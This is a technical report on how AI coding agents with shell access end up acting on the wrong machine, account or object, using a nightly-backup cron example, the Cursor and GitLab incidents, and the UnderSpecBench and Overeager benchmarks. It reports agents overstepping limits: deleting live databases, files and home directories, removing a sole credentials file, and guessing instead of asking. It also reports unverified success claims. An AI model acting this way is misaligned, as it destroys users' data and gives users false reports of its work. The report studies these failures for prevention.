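# Why AI agents with shell access make configuration mistakes, and how to limit their permissions

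## What happens when an AI agent runs a command

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, having a program carry it out and reading the result. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and test software this way, and people also use them to install programs, change settings and manage servers. For most of this work the agent needs a shell, a program that takes typed commands and runs them with the permissions of a particular user account. Administrators can do almost all their work with commands, so an agent with a shell can do almost all of it too, and can make the same mistakes.

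Some mistakes are in the command itself, such as a misspelled path, while others are in where it runs. The same correct command can run on the test server or the production server, under one account or another. A command's target is everything it acts on: the host (one physical or virtual machine), the account, the directory, the environment and the object, such as a file or a database. The command's text usually specifies only part of its target. The rest depends on the circumstances in which the command starts.

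### One turn of the loop

The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, applies permission rules, runs the commands and returns their output to the model. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's harness. Codex assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action. If it returns a tool call, Codex carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can make hundreds of tool calls before it returns a closing message.

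In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a README file. The model requests `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file, and Codex runs it and returns the contents. The tool call has fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit, but only the command is required. Before the first request, Codex also sends the model a short description of its environment. In the example, this gives the current directory and the type of shell, but not the machine's name or the account. The model can find the name with `hostname` and the account with `whoami`, but it has to request those commands.

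The model learns about a machine only through text, which can be incomplete. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default reads back at most 30,000 characters of a command's output. Once a conversation passes a size limit, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. Commands also return an exit code, which is zero when the command succeeded by its own standard. That standard rarely includes whether the command ran on the intended machine, so a command that adds a line to a schedule returns zero even on the wrong server.

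A Codex turn ends with the model's account of its work, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The loop does not check this account against the state of the machine unless the model runs a command to do so.

### What a command inherits

When one process starts another on Linux or macOS, the new process normally runs on the same host, under the same account and in the same working directory. It also gets a copy of the parent process's environment variables, which are named values that programs can read. A command that an agent issues from a user's laptop therefore runs on that laptop as that user, and it affects that laptop unless it targets another system.

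A command can act on a remote system without naming it. The PostgreSQL database client `psql` connects to the server in the environment variable `PGHOST` if the command doesn't specify one, and Amazon's command-line program picks its cloud account from `AWS_PROFILE`. Configuration files can also set the target, and they last longer than environment variables. `kubectl`, which controls Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers), sends its instructions to whichever cluster its configuration file marks as current, and the user may have selected that cluster last week for an unrelated job.

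A credential is a key, password or token that lets its holder act on a system. Most command-line programs look for one without being told where. For example, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that if the user omits the profile when connecting Codex to Amazon's model service, Codex falls back on the standard AWS credential chain. The chain is a fixed order of places to search, and the first credential found determines which identity Codex uses.

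Harnesses alter this inheritance somewhat. Claude Code reads the user's shell start-up file and applies its aliases and functions, so an alias or function the user defined years ago can change what an agent's command does. Codex lets the user limit which variables commands receive, and it has a filter for names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The filter is meant to stop secrets from leaking, so it lets through `PGHOST` and `AWS_PROFILE`, which hold no secret and only select the command's target.

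### SSH, and why a login may not last

SSH (Secure Shell) is the usual way to run commands on another machine. The command `ssh db-prod` opens an encrypted connection to a server called db-prod, proves the user's identity and starts a shell under an account on that server. The proof is typically a key file on the user's computer. Everything typed next runs on the server until the user logs out. `ssh db-prod hostname` instead runs the single command `hostname` on the server, returns its output and closes the connection.

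The name can be a short alias, which the laptop's `~/.ssh/config` file can map to an address, a port, an account and a key. According to Anthropic's *SSH remote sessions in Claude Desktop on 3P*, administrators can list the permitted hosts in a version of the desktop app for companies that choose their own model provider. To account for aliases, the app checks both the name the user entered and the address that the file resolves it to.

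A person who logs in to a server stays logged in, but whether an agent does depends on its harness. Many harnesses start a new shell for each command, so a login or a change of directory can be lost before the next command runs.

As of December 2026, Claude Code runs every command in a separate process, so a variable set in one command is not available in the next. A change of directory carries over only in the main session, and only if the command runs in the foreground, exits with zero, and ends inside the project directory or another directory the user has added. If it ends anywhere else, Claude Code returns to the project directory and adds a notice to the output. Subagents, which a main agent starts for part of a task, never keep a change of directory. An SSH login doesn't carry over either, so later commands start on the machine where Claude Code runs.

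Codex works differently. Except on Windows, its default command tool since at least May 2026 has been the one OpenAI's *Config basics* lists as `unified_exec`. *pi-unified-exec* (iamwrm, 2026), which copies the design for another harness, describes it more fully. Each call opens a new session and returns after a limited wait. If the process is still running, the model receives a session number and can use it to send more input later. An SSH login can therefore stay open across many steps, but only input sent to that session number reaches the server. A new call starts on the machine where Codex runs. The copy dates from July 2026, and OpenAI may have changed details since.

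What persists between commands varies by tool, even within one company. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a component for developers who build their own harness, keeps a single shell alive, so directories and variables persist, whereas Claude Code does not preserve variables. Docker's *Shell Tool* starts a fresh shell for every call and carries nothing over.

A harness can also run on the server. In Anthropic's remote sessions, the part of Claude Code that runs commands is on the SSH host, and only the interface stays on the laptop. Every shell command and file edit therefore happens on the server, without the laptop's `AWS_*` variables. OpenAI's *Remote connections* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, which uses the connected host's files, credentials and permissions. In these sessions, a command that names no host runs on the server, not on the laptop as it would in an ordinary session.

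### Scheduled jobs

Most commands finish in seconds, but some keep running in the background. In Gemini CLI, Google's harness, a command ending in `&` returns immediately while its process keeps running, according to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*. In most unattended sessions, Claude Code stops background commands after 30 minutes unless the model requests a longer limit, up to a default maximum of two hours.

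No such limit applies to a scheduled job, which is a command stored on a host or with a hosted service that runs repeatedly at set times without anyone starting it. The agent only writes the schedule entry. A separate program, with no connection to the agent's session, starts the job.

The oldest scheduler in common use on Linux and other Unix-like systems is cron. It keeps a table for each account, called a crontab, in which each line has five time fields and a command. For example, `0 2 * * *` means 02:00 every day. The `crontab` program edits the table of the account that runs it, unless the command names another account. Most Linux distributions also have systemd, which puts a job's times in a timer file and its command in a service file. These files can be set up for the whole machine or for a single user. On a Mac, launchd also separates the machine's jobs, called daemons, from those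 of a logged-in user, called agents (no relation to AI agents). Hosted schedulers, such as GitHub's scheduled workflows, keep the timetable off the user's machines and run the job with whatever credentials the user has stored with the service.

If the machine is asleep at the scheduled time, cron skips the run, whereas launchd starts it when the machine wakes. The time of the run also depends on the host's time zone. Many servers use UTC, so 02:00 there may be evening or mid-morning for the person who asked.

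Some agents have their own scheduler. Nous Research's Hermes Agent stores its jobs in a file in the user's home directory, and a background process checks every 60 seconds for jobs that are due, using the machine's local time. The company's *Cron Troubleshooting* adds that every run starts a fresh agent session, so an agent may decide again what to do each time. A job still runs even if it cannot deliver its result to the user's chat.

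A misplaced scheduled job matters more than most misplaced commands because it first runs hours later, often after the session has closed, and then keeps running until somebody finds it. A mistaken one-off command leaves its output in the session, where the user or the model may notice it.

### Whose rights the agent has

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which limits the damage a mistake can do. They also held that access should require explicit permission, so that "the default situation is lack of access". In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues quote both passages and argue that coding agents routinely reverse this default, because a harness opens shells and network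 connections under its operator's identity as soon as it is installed.

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent would have only the rights its task requires. Agents usually have ambient authority instead, meaning rights that a process holds merely because of who started it. An agent started from a user's terminal can normally read or delete anything the user can, and log in wherever the user's keys work, whether or not the task requires it. Some harnesses narrow these rights with a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces, and many ask a person to approve certain actions, but without such limits the agent has the user's full access.

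Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes the problem in terms of a model, its tools, the environment they run in and the privileges available there. Risk arises when the privileges exceed the minimum for the task and pass through the tools unchecked. Goel assumes agents that are "benign but fallible", which suits configuration mistakes because they can happen without an attacker. In an experiment with an agent built on GPT-5.1, Goel left secrets in the environment variables and had the agent run untrusted commands. It behaved unsafely in all ten runs without safeguards. The scenario was designed to show the problem, so ten runs are little evidence of how often it happens in practice, but they confirm that any command can read a credential left in the environment.

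Norm Hardy's paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988) helps explain why ambient authority makes it so easy to act on the wrong target. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both name an object and carry the right to act on it. A program that holds a capability for only one server cannot act on another. Under ambient authority, the user's rights cover many servers, and the command or an inherited default separately determines which one is used. If that is the wrong server, the system still runs the command because the user's rights are valid there.

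### The backup example

The sections below return to this hypothetical example. A user starts an agent in a terminal on a laptop and types "set up the nightly backup". The user means a single job that runs at 02:00 under the `backup` account on the production database server, db-prod. The agent can also reach db-stage, a test server that runs the same software and holds a copy of the database with invented customers.

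| Machine | Role | How the agent reaches it | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | The user's own computer, where the harness runs | Directly, as the user | Nothing |
| db-stage | Test database server | SSH, with the user's key | Nothing |
| db-prod | Production database server | SSH, with the same key | One new job |

The agent can use two important credentials on the laptop from its first command, because it runs as the user and the files are in the user's home directory. The first is the SSH key, which both servers accept for the user's personal account. On each server, that account may use `sudo` to run commands as other accounts, including root, which has unrestricted access. The second is a file of saved database passwords, with an administrator's entry for each of the two databases.

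Both servers use cron, are set to the user's local time, and have a working backup script at `/usr/local/bin/backup-db`. The only correct result is one new line, `0 2 * * * /usr/local/bin/backup-db`, in the `backup` account's crontab on db-prod, with every existing line there intact and no new job anywhere else. The request specifies only that the job is a backup and that it runs nightly, so the agent has to get the hour, host and account from somewhere else.

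## How a command reaches the wrong machine, account or environment

A wrong-target error is an action on a host, environment or object other than the one the user meant. It can happen even when the command's text is correct. In the backup example, `crontab` would accept the line `0 2 * * * /usr/local/bin/backup-db` on the laptop, db-stage or db-prod, because it checks only the line's syntax, not whether the script exists or the machine has a database to back up.

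### The layers of a target

A target has several layers. Where the command's text leaves a layer open, a default fills it.

| Layer | What selects it if the command does not | Correct value in the backup example |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The machine where the harness starts commands | db-prod |
| Account | The account the shell runs under | `backup` |
| Container | The container the shell is inside, if any | None |
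| Directory | The inherited working directory | Any, because the script's path is complete |
| Environment | Inherited variables and configuration files | Settings that lead to the production database |
| Object | The program's own default, such as the current account's crontab | The `backup` account's crontab, with its existing lines intact |

A container is a group of processes that shares its host's operating system kernel but has its own file system and usually its own host name. It looks much like a separate machine to a program inside it.

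A command can be right in five of these layers, wrong in the sixth, and still return exit code zero. An error appears only when the wrong target lacks something the command needs, which rarely happens with test servers. db-stage resembles db-prod so that whatever works on one will work on the other, but this similarity also removes most of the errors that would reveal a mix-up.

Checking one layer doesn't verify the others. If `hostname` prints `db-prod`, the agent knows which machine it is on, but not which database the backup script will contact. An SSH alias such as `db-prod` can set both the account and the address without showing them in the command, so an outdated entry in `~/.ssh/config` can send a correct-looking command to an old server.

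After a command returns exit code zero, the agent usually tells the user that the work is done. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which classifies agent failures and trains small models to detect them, lists unverified success claims as a separate type of failure. Such a claim can be false even when the command succeeded, because the command may have run on the wrong target.

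### Misplacing the backup job

If `sudo` doesn't ask for a password, this command sets up the backup correctly:

```
ssh db-prod "(sudo crontab -u backup -l; echo '0 2 * * * /usr/local/bin/backup-db') | sudo crontab -u backup -"
```

The command logs in to db-prod, prints the `backup` account's existing table, adds the new line, and passes the result to `crontab -`, which replaces the old table with its input. The outer quotation marks send everything inside them to the server. Small changes to the command, or to the conditions it runs under, can put the job in the wrong place.

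Suppose the agent splits the work into two steps, as a person at a keyboard would:

```
ssh db-prod
(crontab -l; echo '0 2 * * * /usr/local/bin/backup-db') | crontab -
```

When a person types these lines, the second one runs on the server. In a harness that starts a new process for each command, the first call typically logs in, receives no further input, logs out and returns zero. The second call then runs on the laptop and writes the job into the user's own crontab. If the agent had named the account with `-u backup`, a Mac would have rejected the command because it has no `backup` account. Debian and Ubuntu create one by default, so a laptop running either could have accepted the command.

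The job can also land on the laptop when the agent does everything in one line:

```
ssh db-prod crontab -l | { cat; echo '0 2 * * * /usr/local/bin/backup-db'; } | crontab -
```

Without quotation marks around the remote part, the laptop's shell splits the line at each `|` before SSH starts, so only `crontab -l` reaches the server. The final `crontab -` runs on the laptop and replaces the laptop's table with a copy of the server's jobs plus the new one. The laptop may then run jobs meant for production as well.

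Even on the right host, the job can go into the wrong account's table. By default, cron keeps each user's table under `/var/spool/cron` in a file named after that user, according to the programming tutorial site Baeldung. If the agent leaves out both `sudo` and `-u backup`, the job goes into the table of the user's personal account on db-prod; if it leaves out only `-u backup`, the job goes into root's table. In either case, running `crontab -l` under the same account prints the new line, so a quick check by the agent appears to confirm the work.

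The job can also end up inside a container. Suppose db-prod runs PostgreSQL in a Docker container named `pg`, and the agent has been inspecting the database with `docker exec pg`. If the agent edits the schedule the same way, the entry goes into the container's file system. Many containers run only one program and no cron service, so the job never runs. If cron is running there, the job works until someone replaces the container, usually at the next upgrade, because the new container starts from an image without the entry. An agent whose harness runs in a development container on the laptop can lose a job in the same way.

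A job can be in the right table on the right host and still copy the wrong database. Cron starts jobs with very few environment variables, so people often define the missing ones in the table itself. An agent that first tried the script against the test database might carry its setting over to db-prod:

```
PGHOST=db-stage
0 2 * * * /usr/local/bin/backup-db
```

If the script relies on `PGHOST` and the `backup` account's password works on both databases, db-prod will now connect to db-stage every night and save a valid backup of the invented customer records.

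If db-prod used UTC and the user lived in New York, a job set for 02:00 would run at 21:00 New York time in winter and 22:00 in summer, when people might still be using the database. An agent can also make the opposite mistake by assuming that every server uses UTC. It may convert 02:00 in New York to `0 7 * * *`, and on a server that keeps local time, the backup would then start at 07:00. The documentation for moadim, a program that runs coding agents on a schedule through the host's crontab, includes an instruction to AI agents not to convert times to UTC first.

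The shortest command for adding a job is also the most destructive one here:

```
echo '0 2 * * * /usr/local/bin/backup-db' | sudo crontab -u backup -
```

On db-prod, this puts the right line in the right account's table and removes every other line. Red Hat's *Why crontab is deleted when running on 'crontab' or 'crontab -' command* shows the same behaviour, and that empty input leaves an empty table. Red Hat calls this expected and recommends `crontab -e`, which opens the table in a text editor. An interactive editor is awkward for an agent whose commands have no terminal attached, so piping text into `crontab -` is easier. According to the linuxblog.io article *Crontab Deleted by Mistake*, cron keeps no second copy from which to restore a deleted table.

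An agent can lose the old lines even when it tries to preserve them. It might fetch the table into a file on the laptop, add a line and send the file back. If the connection fails during the fetch, the file is empty when the agent adds its line, and sending it back installs a table that contains only the new job.

Finally, the agent might not use cron at all. Many harnesses have their own scheduler, and an agent can interpret "set up the nightly backup" as a request to use it. Anthropic lists three scheduling options for Claude Code. Cloud tasks by default run on Anthropic's machines from a fresh copy of a repository, without access to local files. Desktop tasks run on the user's machine, which must be switched on, and `/loop` also needs an open session. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, scheduled tasks that Anthropic describes as remote can run while the user's computer is asleep.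 On some plans, though, tasks that users created before October 6 to run on their own computers stay there, so two tasks in one list can run on different hosts. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, runs scheduled jobs inside its Gateway, a background service, and stores them under `~/.openclaw/cron/` on the machine that hosts the service. None of these jobs appears in the `backup` account's crontab on db-prod.

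| Failure | Cause | What shows days later |
|---|---|---|
| The job is on the laptop | The SSH login ended, or the laptop's shell ran the last part of the line | db-prod has no new backups. The laptop has a "not found" error for each night it was awake |
| The job is in the user's personal table | `sudo` and `-u backup` are missing | Backups fail with permission errors, or stop when an administrator removes the user's account |
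| The job is in root's table | `-u backup` is missing | Backups exist but belong to root, so the `backup` account may be unable to manage them |
| The job is in a container | The agent edited the schedule through `docker exec` | Backups never start, or stop on the day somebody replaces the container |
| The job copies db-stage | `PGHOST` names the test server | A fresh file appears every night, with invented customers in it |
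| The job runs at the wrong hour | The host's time zone differs from the one the agent assumed | The files' times are off by a fixed number of hours, and the database is slow when people are using it |
| The other jobs are gone | The agent piped one line into `crontab -` | The backup works, but the output of every older job ends on the day of the change |
| The job is in the agent's own scheduler | The agent used its built-in feature instead of cron | The task appears in the agent's list and not in the crontab. Its runs fail if they cannot reach db-prod |

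The nightly copy of db-stage is probably the hardest of these mistakes to notice. The job runs on time, exits with zero and leaves a file of plausible size, so a monitor that checks only for a recent file would pass it. The user may discover the mistake when they try to restore production data from the copy.

### Commands that ran on the wrong host

Duke University warns in *Access via AI Agents* that an agent connecting by SSH to the ordinary address of the university's computing cluster runs its commands on a shared login node. Login nodes are for light work such as managing files, while compute nodes do the heavy calculation. Duke therefore provides settings for an alias, `dcc-agent`. Connecting through it reserves a compute node, or reuses one, and then forwards the agent's commands there.

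Duke's description of its cluster comes from the people who run it, so there is little reason to doubt it, though it doesn't report any damage. The ordinary address still works, and Duke's instruction to avoid it is in a text file for the agent to read. An agent that overlooks the instruction lands on the login node, where its commands will usually succeed. To check that the agent is connecting to the right place, Duke suggests having it run `ssh dcc-agent hostname`, which should never print the name of a login node.

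Harnesses can also send commands to the wrong host without any error by the model. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can work on a remote machine over SSH. *Background subagent silently falls back to local machine execution* (Strojniak, 2026), a user's May post on the Cursor forum, describes a session that began correctly on a remote Linux host. After about 30 tool calls, commands such as `ls` and `git log` began returning no output with an exit code of zero. The main agent then started a subagent and gave it the full path of the project on the remote host, but Cursor ran the subagent on the user's Mac. The subagent searched the Mac for the project, found an old copy with different unsaved work, and overwrote it.

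Two other users in the thread described variants. In one, the subagent worked on the correct host, but the main agent's next commands ran on the Mac. In the other, the subagent's database tool connected to the database of an unrelated project that was open on the same computer. That subagent stopped before writing anything because the user had told every subagent to start by printing its host, directory and account and running a trivial database query.

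lordofpurewhite, in *Agent switches execution environment from remote Linux to local Windows PowerShell*, reported the same kind of switch on Windows in June 2026, with a different company's model. A later update ended the problem for that user. Cursor's staff confirmed in both threads that this was a known fault in how the program routed commands, and shipped fixes. The fault is therefore well established, although the overwritten files and the mistaken database connection rest on the users' own accounts.

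While users waited for the fix, Cursor's staff told them to state the full remote directory in every command call, which forced the call to run on the remote machine. One user found that this worked for five to ten subagents after a restart and then failed again. The harness can therefore send a command to the wrong machine even when the agent names the right one.

### Commands that hit the wrong object on the right host

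The best-known cases of 2026 involve deletion, and in most of them the command ran on the correct host. In July a developer connected Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to the live database of a personal web project and let it run commands on its own. Antipov (2026) gives the technical details in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"). The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through stored changes called migrations. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, a harmless-sounding command that compares two versions of a structure.

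To make the comparison, Prisma needs a shadow database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds from the migrations. The agent passed the live database's address in the option `--shadow-database-url`, so Prisma emptied the live database and rebuilt it from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including the site's users, its reviews and about 130 entries for software tools. Two of the tables disappeared altogether because the migrations didn't include them.

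The program, credentials and syntax were valid, but one option had the wrong value. A database's address doesn't show whether its owner considers the database disposable, so Prisma had no way to check. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources. The account comes from the developer's Reddit post, which included logs. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), from the security company Secure.com, relies on the same post, so its agreement with Antipov is not independent confirmation. The story is credible because it fits how Prisma uses a shadow database, but the only evidence for the extent of the loss is the developer's account.

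In September another developer reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds on a Windows computer. They had asked Claude Code to refresh a second copy of a project. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something"), reports that the existing script couldn't refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

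The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The developer attributes the rest to the live project. The deletion also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. The path given to the script was correct, but the junctions extended the deletion to folders outside it, so reading the command before it ran would probably not have revealed the problem.

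The evidence is weaker than for the Prisma case because all the coverage goes back to one person's description. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has since deleted the Reddit post, and Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarizes TechRadar's article.

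Other cases involve home directories. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis after Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. `rm -rf` deletes folders without asking. The first three folders were plausible targets within a project, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that an agent mistook a home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes another loss to a collision between variables, meaning that a name in the command held the wrong value. These cases show that agents make this error with different commands and in different layers, but not how common it is, since the press reports spectacular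 losses and leaves out sessions in which nothing happened.

### GitLab's deletion of its own database

People ran commands on the wrong host long before agents did. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives a timeline of one such error. GitLab, which hosts software projects, had a primary database server, `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`, and a standby copy, `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`. Under heavy load, the standby had fallen too far behind to catch up. To rebuild it, engineers had to empty its data directory and copy everything from the primary.

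A GitLab engineer emptied the directory on db2, but the copying program then hung without a useful message. After several attempts, at about 23:30 UTC, one of the engineers suspected that the failed copies had left files behind and went to empty the directory again, but ran the command on db1 instead. The engineer noticed and stopped it after a second or two, but around 300 GB had already been deleted. About 4.5 GB remained, according to GitLab's first incident report. GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost about six hours of changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

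Deleting the directory was a normal step in the repair and had been correct on db2 shortly before. The two host names differed by one character. Knowing PostgreSQL better would not have helped the engineers tell which server they were on, though they might have skipped the second deletion, because the copying program was only waiting for the primary to start sending data.

The same postmortem contains the closest known parallel to the backup example. GitLab had a job that exported the database every 24 hours, but it ran on an application server instead of the database server. The software there selected the version of the export program based on the local data directory. The application server had no such directory, so the software defaulted to version 9.2, which couldn't export a 9.6 database and stopped with an error. Cron sent emails about the failures, but the receiving mail server rejected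 them because they lacked the required authentication. When GitLab's engineers tried to restore the database, they found the backup storage folder empty. They recovered from a snapshot that a colleague had taken six hours earlier for an unrelated test.

A limited search of issue trackers and postmortems in 2026 found no documented case of an AI agent installing a scheduled job on the wrong host. The closest case involving an agent was a task that ran at the wrong time. Aident AI's *Codex Scheduled Tasks Running at Wrong Times* describes an August 2026 report about a Windows user's Codex task, whose set times included 13:00 and 14:30. At about 13:22, Codex showed the next run as due in 40 minutes, and it later ran the task at times outside the user's rules, apparently because of a fault in the scheduler. The lack of a wrong-host case is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. Someone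 who finds a stray crontab line can delete it in seconds and has little reason to report it, whereas a wiped database causes an outage and often leads to a postmortem. Controlled tests, covered in the next section, are a better guide to how often agents choose the wrong target.

### What differs when an agent makes the error

GitLab's engineer noticed the mistake while the command was still running. An agent often can't, because in most harnesses the model receives a command's output only after the command ends or a waiting period expires, and it can't interrupt the command in between. In the Windows case, the agent told the developer that it had broken something only after its script, which deleted about 540 files per second, had finished. Stopping the deletion after two seconds was too late to save GitLab's database, but it would have saved most of the files from a script like that one.

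People also have cues that an agent lacks. An interactive shell prints a prompt before each command, often showing the account and host, and an administrator may keep production in a separate window with a different colour. One of GitLab's planned remedies was to change the prompt on every server so that engineers could more easily tell hosts and environments apart. This doesn't help an agent whose harness starts a new shell for each command, because that shell prints no prompt. In a session that stays open, as in Codex, the prompt can appear in the output, but the model has to pick it out from the other text.

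Without those cues, the model relies on what is already in the conversation. If `ssh db-prod` and the server's welcome message appear near the top, they stay there after the connection closes, and the next command's output may not show that the host has changed. For example, a successful `crontab -` prints nothing on any host. When a harness condenses a long conversation, the summary may mention that the agent was working on db-prod but omit that the login had ended. One of the Cursor users asked the main agent for its current directory and got a path on the Mac. One or two calls later, the directory was back on the remote host. The agent recognised the problem only after the user asked, and explained that its "shell state was stale".

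Empty output makes this worse. If a faulty connection returns nothing and an exit code of zero, as it did in Cursor, a model that tried to read the existing crontab can reasonably conclude that it is empty. The model may then install a one-line crontab, erasing the existing jobs.

A tired engineer may skip running `hostname` and `whoami` before a change, but an agent can run them every time if its instructions or harness require it. GitLab's engineers had been dealing with an overloaded database for more than four hours when one of them typed the command on db1.

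## Why agents guess instead of asking, and do more than they were asked

An agent asked to "set up the nightly backup" hasn't been told which hour, host or account to use. It can look for these details on the machines it can reach, ask the user, or choose plausible values and carry on. To measure how often agents choose badly, several research groups have given them harmless requests in controlled environments and compared the state of the machine before and after.

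These tests count both wrong-target errors and over-scope actions, which are broader or more destructive than the task needed. An action can be over-scope even when its target is right, as when an agent adds the backup line to the correct crontab on db-prod but deletes the other jobs there.

### Requests that leave something out

For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each has a precedent in a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. GitLab's 2017 data deletion is the precedent for the tasks that destroy data, and the paper also cites an agent that deleted the production database of a company, PocketOS, while working on a test environment. The researchers worded the request for each task in 32 ways, keeping the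 environment and the correct action the same, to produce the 2,208 prompts in their benchmark, UnderSpecBench.

The wordings vary in intent (how clearly the request states what to do), target (how exactly it identifies the object) and blast radius (how much damage a mistake could do, and whether anyone could undo it). Intent and target have four levels each, and blast radius has two. If the backup request were one of the tasks, the most exact target would be "the `backup` account's crontab on db-prod", and the vaguest might be "the database box". Only the wording changes, so a higher blast radius means the request describes a shared production system instead of a contained development one.

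The agents worked in isolated containers, with approval prompts switched off. They used real tools where possible and close imitations of heavier ones such as `kubectl`. After each run, a script compared the changes with lists of the objects the agent should have changed and those it should have left alone. Anyone can reproduce the scores because no language model judged whether an action was safe.

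Agents crossed a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the harness and model. They took no action in many runs, so the share of all runs is lower, at 27.0 to 46.3%. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of "runs" without saying that it counts only runs in which the agent acted. The higher range measures how good the agents' guesses were, and the lower range measures how often a request in this set led to a mistake.

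An agent's rate of boundary crossings across all runs can differ a good deal from its rate among the runs in which it acted. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, crossed a boundary in 27.0% of all runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, did so in 46.3%. Among the runs in which they acted, the rate was about 56% for both. DeepSeek-v4's guesses were no worse than Haiku's, but it acted on 83.0% of requests, compared with 48.4% for Haiku.

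| What the wording changed | Agent acted | Wrong target, when it acted | Over-scope, when it acted | Correct and nothing more, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, from clearest to vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Target, from exact to vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Blast radius, from low to high | 65.5% → 64.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

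These figures pool all five combinations of harness and model, and they give the most weight to DeepSeek-v4, the model most inclined to act.

The vagueness of the target matters far more than anything else. Wrong-target errors rose from 9.6% to 75.1% as the target became vaguer, but this doesn't mean that the agents became more careless. At the vaguest level, several objects fit the request, and its wording doesn't show which one the user meant. For comparison, a blind choice among four equally plausible objects would be wrong 75% of the time. The mistake is to act at all, which the agents did on 59.5% of these requests. In a real company, an agent might have found the answer in documentation or an earlier conversation, which the test containers lacked.

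Naming the exact target removed most wrong-target errors but only some of the overreach. The agent still went beyond the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which it acted.

The blast radius result is the most worrying for anyone who plans to give an agent access to production. Suppose a guess is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong action does harm *L*, and interrupting the user does harm *c*. Asking is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*. Moving the same task to a shared production system raises *L* and leaves *p* and *c* about the same, so an agent should act less often there. The agents acted on 65.5% of the low-stakes requests and 64.0% of the high-stakes ones, and no combination of harness and model lowered its rate by more than about five points for high-stakes requests. This part of the test was weaker than the others because blast radius had only two levels, but a careful human administrator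 would probably have shown a larger difference.

Agents also went beyond the necessary scope more often in tasks that required editing something many services share, where a change meant for one service can affect the rest. In tasks that change one self-contained object, such as a branch or a build file, they did so in 14.4 to 37.6% of all runs, depending on the kind of task. In tasks that change something shared, the rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic routing, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The 77.2% is rough because the group is small (the paper lists seven tasks in one place and counts three in another). A crontab carries the same risk on a smaller scale, since all of an account's jobs share one table.

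Ji and colleagues also recorded how often a run ended with a question the user could have answered. Agents asked more as the target became vaguer. In Claude Code, a higher blast radius raised the rate only from 42.0% to 47.1%, and the rate fell from 63.1% to 49.6% between the two vaguest levels of intent. Their explanation is that a missing target gives the agent a definite question, because it can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. If that is right, an agent that has found both db-stage and db-prod has an obvious question to ask, but one that has found only db-stage may not realize there is anything to ask.

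This test used Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, which are small or old by the standards of December 2026, so current models probably make fewer of these errors. The finding that a missing target does more harm than a vague intention seems more likely to hold for newer models, because no model can learn a fact from a request that omits it.

### Going beyond what the user allowed

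UnderSpecBench mostly tests requests that leave out details. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests requests that an agent can complete without exceeding its permission, and looks for anything extra the agent does. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the production database's credentials. A careful agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Three of the four harnesses in the paper's illustration deleted `.env.old`.

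Many tests of this kind tell the agent in the prompt what it may touch. To find out whether this affects the result, Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios, each with and without a paragraph on the permitted scope, and ran both versions in Claude Code. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model. The share rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, another Chinese model.

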